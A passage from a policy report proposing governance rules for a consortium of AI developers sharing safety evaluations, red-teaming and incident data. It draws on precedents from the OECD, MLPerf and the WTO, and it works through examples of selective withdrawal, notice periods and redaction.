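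Some decisions have to apply to every member. The OECD admits new members by unanimous vote. It may unanimously allow abstention in a particular case, but the admission still applies to the members that abstained. A consortium would need the same exception to its opt-out rule for admitting members and for the security rules that protect shared data.

The agreement must also specify whether members may decline to share individual items or only decline whole activities. Under the second rule, one sensitive record may keep a member out of an activity entirely. Declining item by item, as in the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, makes it easier to join, but the other members cannot tell what is missing. A log of how many items each member withheld, and in which categories, would reduce that problem without revealing what the items contain.

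A consortium can require notice from members that want to leave. An OECD member must give twelve months' notice but does not have to give reasons. Notice stops a member from leaving immediately after a bad result and gives the others time to replace its money and staff. A year would be long for AI developers, which may release several models in that time, and some would hesitate to join on those terms.

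### Withdrawing after seeing the results

MLPerf's sample schedule lets companies pull out very late:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Thursday, week 0 | Last chance to tell the chair that a company will not submit |
| Friday, week 0 | Companies submit at 1 pm, and the chair distributes a summary of the results at 1:30 pm |
| Weeks 1 and 2 | Companies file and answer objections |
| Wednesday, week 3 | Last chance to withdraw some or all results |
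| Wednesday, week 4 | MLCommons publishes the results |

A company therefore has 19 days to study the summary before deciding whether its own results should appear. Allowing companies to withdraw makes sense because reviewers may find a mistake that a company cannot correct in time, and companies may be more willing to submit if they know they can withdraw. The schedule does not show how often companies withdraw, the committee's deliberations are confidential, and MLCommons deletes the private collection of submissions after the next relevant round.

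Late withdrawal from a safety evaluation would make the published results look better than the full results. Suppose testers attack six models, and the attacks succeed 4%, 6%, 8%, 12%, 18% and 24% of the time. The average is 12%. If the two developers with the worst results withdraw, the published average falls to 7.5%, and the worst published result is 12%. The developer with that result is now in last place, which gives it a reason to withdraw too.

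Selective withdrawal can bias the published average even if the models are equally safe. Suppose attacks on all six models succeed 10% of the time, but measurement errors produce three results of 8% and three of 12%. If the developers with 12% withdraw, readers see an average of 8%.

An early opt-out deadline does not remove the bias in the published results, because a developer that expects a bad result can stay out from the start. However, the developer has to decide without knowing its own score, its competitors' scores or how random errors affected the results. A missing result also does more harm in a safety evaluation than in a speed test, because customers most need to know about the least safe model but lose little if a slow computer is left out of a table.

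Publishing withdrawals would help. TPC (2026), which runs benchmarks for database systems, publishes a list of withdrawn results for its TPC-R benchmark. The list has columns for the vendor, the system, its score, and the dates of submission and withdrawal. In June 2026 it covered only the previous four months and was empty. An AI consortium could keep entries on such a list permanently.

### Naming the tested system

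An MLPerf submission must identify the company and describe its hardware and software in detail, including the type of processor and the number of accelerators (chips that do most of the AI computing). The company may give the system any name. If a processor is not yet on the market, the company may leave out some details, such as the number of cores, until the processor is available.

A consortium could treat unreleased AI models similarly. The report would name the developer and give the model a temporary label, and the developer would have to confirm on the day of release which product the model became. Readers could then check whether the developer sold the version that the consortium tested. Leaving models unnamed, as the government institutes did in their agent exercise, is easier for developers to accept but gives customers no information they can act on.

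### Reasons to take part

MLPerf lets everyone read its official results but gives contributors a head start and a mark of quality, which is milder than reserving results for contributors. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow only members and approved test partners to submit results for review, and require anyone else who runs the benchmark to describe its results as unverified. According to a discussion among MLCommons participants, companies that submitted nothing must also wait two weeks after official publication before releasing their own results.

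In one case from the same discussion, a company submits results only for ResNet50, an image-recognition benchmark, and then obtains unverified results for GPT-3, a language benchmark. It is unclear whether the company has contributed enough to skip the wait. An incident exchange would have the same problem if one trivial report entitled a member to everyone else's serious ones. But withholding an urgent warning from a member that had contributed nothing would put that member's users at risk, so it makes more sense to send warnings to every member and reserve the detailed analysis for contributors.

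The OECD's founding treaty set a participation threshold that fell on a fixed date. Twenty governments signed the treaty in December 1960, and it would take effect at once if all of them ratified it before 30 September 1961. From that date, fifteen ratifications were enough. The lower threshold kept a few slow parliaments from holding up the rest, but it also meant that no single government's ratification was essential, not even that of the United States. A consortium whose project depends on particular models would have to name those models in its threshold.

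Sharing costs makes it easier for smaller members to join. The OECD divides its general expenses among all members according to an agreed scale and can finance other work differently. ESA's members choose how much to contribute to each optional programme. The WTO pays its panelists' expenses from its own budget, so the governments in a dispute do not pay the people who judge them. A consortium that paid its testers from a common fund would likewise avoid having developers pay their own evaluators.

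A clearing house, such as the one MITRE runs for airlines, makes contributing less risky, but it costs money, adds delay and becomes a target for hackers.

Review dates keep a bad rule or an abandoned project from lasting indefinitely. At the WTO, a panel loses its authority if its work stops for more than twelve months. Once members adopt a ruling, they usually put the losing government's compliance back on the agenda six months after setting a deadline for it, and keep it there until the issue is resolved. A consortium could follow up on unfixed flaws in the same way. But if its whole agreement also expired on a fixed date, reluctant members could demand concessions at every renewal.

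### Comment, delay and redaction

The right to comment is the weakest form of publication consent. For example, a WTO panel first sends the two governments in a dispute its summary of the facts and arguments, then an interim report with its findings. The governments can ask the panel to review specific points, and the panel must discuss those points in its final report. They cannot require changes, and they are not present when the panel writes the report. This procedure lets them catch factual errors but leaves the conclusions to the panel.

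Members can also comment under their own names. In June 2026, MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) published statements of about 300 words from the companies, with a note that they did not represent MLCommons' views. AMD's statement praised its "most comprehensive MLPerf Training submission to date". The statements read like advertising, but they let companies give their own account without altering the results.

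A limited delay gives a developer time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it. The delay has to end on a set date, because one that lasts "until the problem is fixed" lets a slow developer block publication indefinitely. WTO panels, for example, normally have six months to report to the parties and at most nine to send the report to all members.

WTO rules partly address redactions that hide evidence. A dispute panel may not reveal confidential information without the provider's permission, but if a government marks part of its written argument as confidential, any other member can ask for a publishable summary. A consortium could similarly require a developer that redacted the workings of its monitoring system to state publicly what kind of misbehaviour the system missed.

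### A proposal from 2023

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a body that would connect AI developers, independent evaluators and governments. The body would set standards, certify evaluators and coordinate the response when a test revealed a dangerous ability.

The AI consortium's proposers left most of its governance open and doubted that any perfect arrangement exists. One option was to follow CERN, the European physics laboratory, where the main funders decide on general objectives and budgets while researchers control much of the daily work. CERN's member states contribute according to their national income but have one vote each. The consortium's founding members would probably have to agree on the first standards by consensus. Later discoveries of dangerous abilities would prompt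 revisions.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also worried about conflicts of interest and suggested that members without a conflict could make decisions and write standards, while others, such as developers, might be passive members. MLPerf, by contrast, lets competitors vote even on their own results. Hassabis's 2026 plan would involve developers but give independent members a majority on the board. Passive membership offers the most protection against developers writing lenient tests, but it gives them less reason to supply their models. A consortium could compromise by letting developers vote on a test's design but not on objections to their own scores.

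The 2023 proposal would also have let the consortium assign evaluators to each model, because developers that choose their own might favour lenient ones. This could require fixed prices, which the paper notes might conflict with US antitrust law. The paper also discusses hiding evaluators' identities from developers, but describes this as unlikely to work in such a small field. In 2026, both OpenAI's programme and the White House accord let companies choose their own evaluators.

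The paper listed ways the body could fail, including free riding, companies joining only to shape the rules in their favour, and dependence on one large member. It offered several ideas for keeping the body independent and expert, but no tested way to make developers cooperate.

### Sample rules for three kinds of activity

The rules below are proposals written for this report, and no consortium has adopted them. They assume six developers and a neutral secretariat that none of them controls. The numbers are starting points for negotiation. None of the rules lets members vote on whether or when a company releases a model, since such a vote could break competition law.

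**Shared evaluation**

1. Any member may propose an evaluation. It passes if at least two members support it in writing and nobody sustains an objection within 15 working days.
2. An objection must give written reasons and identify a harm that the objector could not avoid by staying out.
3. Members opt in, and the work starts if four of them sign up. They may drop out until the day before the first test.
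4. If the secretariat finds a fault in the set-up, it repeats the test and keeps both results.
5. Participants vote on technical disputes they cannot settle by discussion, but not on disputes about their own results.
6. The secretariat removes details that would help attackers. Participants then have 20 days to comment and may each add a 300-word statement.
7. The report names every participant and model. The secretariat publishes it ten days later unless all participants agree to stop it.

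A developer that expects a bad score can decline to join, but it cannot withdraw after seeing the results. Some developers would probably join only if they could withdraw. The evaluation would therefore cover fewer models, but its results would be easier to trust.

**Joint red-teaming**

1. Only members that sign a contract take part, and silence never counts as consent.
2. The contract lists the systems, the access and the safeguards that each company will switch off. Work starts only when every system essential to the project is on the list.
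3. Testers report a serious flaw to the tested company immediately and to the other participants after 14 days, or sooner if it also affects their models.
4. A company may end the testers' access at any time but may not withdraw findings they have already made.
5. Ninety days after the last test, the secretariat publishes the number of serious flaws found in each system, how many remain open, how long the testers worked on it, and any access the company refused.
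6. A company may redact methods and trade secrets if it supplies a public summary. It may not redact the numbers.
7. Unfixed flaws return to the agenda every six months.

The number of hours testers spend on each system matters because a system tested for twice as long may show more flaws without being less safe. The 14-day wait is a compromise, because a flaw found in one model sometimes affects others that nobody has checked.

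**Incident data exchange**

1. Under a standing agreement, members send incident reports to a clearing house by default. Legal reporting duties still apply.
2. A member may withhold a report if it tells the clearing house the category and the reason within ten days.
3. Every member receives urgent warnings. Detailed analysis goes only to members that have sent a report in the past six months or certified that they had nothing to send.
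4. A member may keep its data out of a study until the analysis begins. The study goes ahead if at least four members' data remain.
5. The clearing house publishes combined findings and the total numbers of reports received and withheld. It names a company only with that company's consent.
6. A member may leave on six months' notice. The agreement ends after two years unless the members renew it.

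The minimum of four companies protects anonymity. If only two supplied data, each could subtract its own figures from the total and learn the other's. With four, each could learn only the combined figures of the other three.
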